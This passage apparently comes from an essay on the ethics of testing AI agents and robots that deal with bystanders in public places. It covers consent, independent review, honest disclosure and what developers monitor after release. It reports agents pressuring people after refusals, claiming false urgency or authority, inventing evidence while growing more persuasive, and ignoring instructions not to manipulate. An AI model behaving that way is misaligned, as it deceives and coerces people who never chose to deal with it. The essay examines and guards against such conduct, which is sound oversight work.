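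Visitors who are asked for consent before they meet the robot are no longer really bystanders, but without asking, researchers are experimenting on people who never agreed. *ethical decisions in sensitive research situations* describes a study of spontaneous reactions whose purpose was defeated when an ethics committee required consent before anyone saw the robot. Another case involved recording children with a controversial robot in a public square without asking them or their parents.

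In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) observes that academic and publicly funded researchers often have to meet ethical standards that don't bind companies running much the same experiments. Mollen finds no meaningful difference between the two that would justify this, and argues that collaborations between them create a way to avoid these standards.

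The need for review should depend on what happens to people, since a company could fairly object that every small change in wording is an experiment of sorts and that no committee could review them all. A hospital that counts how many visitors take the next lift is checking its service. If it makes half of its robots pressure people who refuse, to see how many give in, it is experimenting on those people, and someone independent should have to approve it.

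In a public trial, the agent should impose no more on people than the rules would allow after release. Tests of threats or false urgency should take place in simulation. Signs at the entrance should tell people that a trial is under way and how to avoid it, and a staff member should be close enough to step in. Afterwards, people should be able to find out what the trial was for and have their recordings deleted. The hospital should keep the trial away from children and from patients who can't leave.

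If a robot says "I'm an AI" while a hidden researcher chooses its words, the disclosure is false, and the trial breaks the rule it is supposed to test. Either the software must make the decisions or the robot must say that a person is helping to control it.

Researchers can also give the agent instructions that protect the people it deals with. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents dealing with human participants were told not to manipulate, deceive or threaten them, for example by inventing a celebrity's opinion. El and Zou's models did not follow similar instructions, so a live trial also needs a person who can stop it.

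### What to monitor after release

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and real use includes situations that no training covers. A developer should therefore repeat its tests whenever the model, the instructions or the rules change, and keep checking what happens in real contacts:

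- how often the agent asks again after a refusal, or contacts someone who has said "stop";
- how many messages each person gets from all of the company's agents together;
- how often people hang up, opt out or complain, and whether this varies by language or place;
- how often the agent claims urgency or authority that the records don't support;
- any accident in which the agent knew of the danger and gave no warning;
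- how often principals tell the agent to press harder.

A rise in compliance should also prompt a check, because the models in Wei and colleagues' experiments became more persuasive and invented more evidence at the same time. If the share of visitors who give up the lift suddenly rises from 60 to 75 per cent, somebody should read the transcripts before the company counts this as a success.

A low number of complaints proves little, since outsiders often can't find out how to complain. The company should have people read a random sample of transcripts. If 1 per cent of contacts go wrong, 1,000 transcripts will include about ten bad ones. It should also separately sample contacts where the outsider refused, because an agent is most likely to apply pressure after a refusal. It could ask a few outsiders for a rating, but this is another request to people who never chose the agent, so one short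 question to one restaurant worker in a hundred is enough.

Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they get models to follow their published rules and report how well the models do. Those reports should give failures per million contacts and count bystanders separately from users, because users far outnumber bystanders in the company's ratings. The company should also decide before release what failure rate would make it pause the agent, because choosing that rate honestly will be much harder once the agent is making money.
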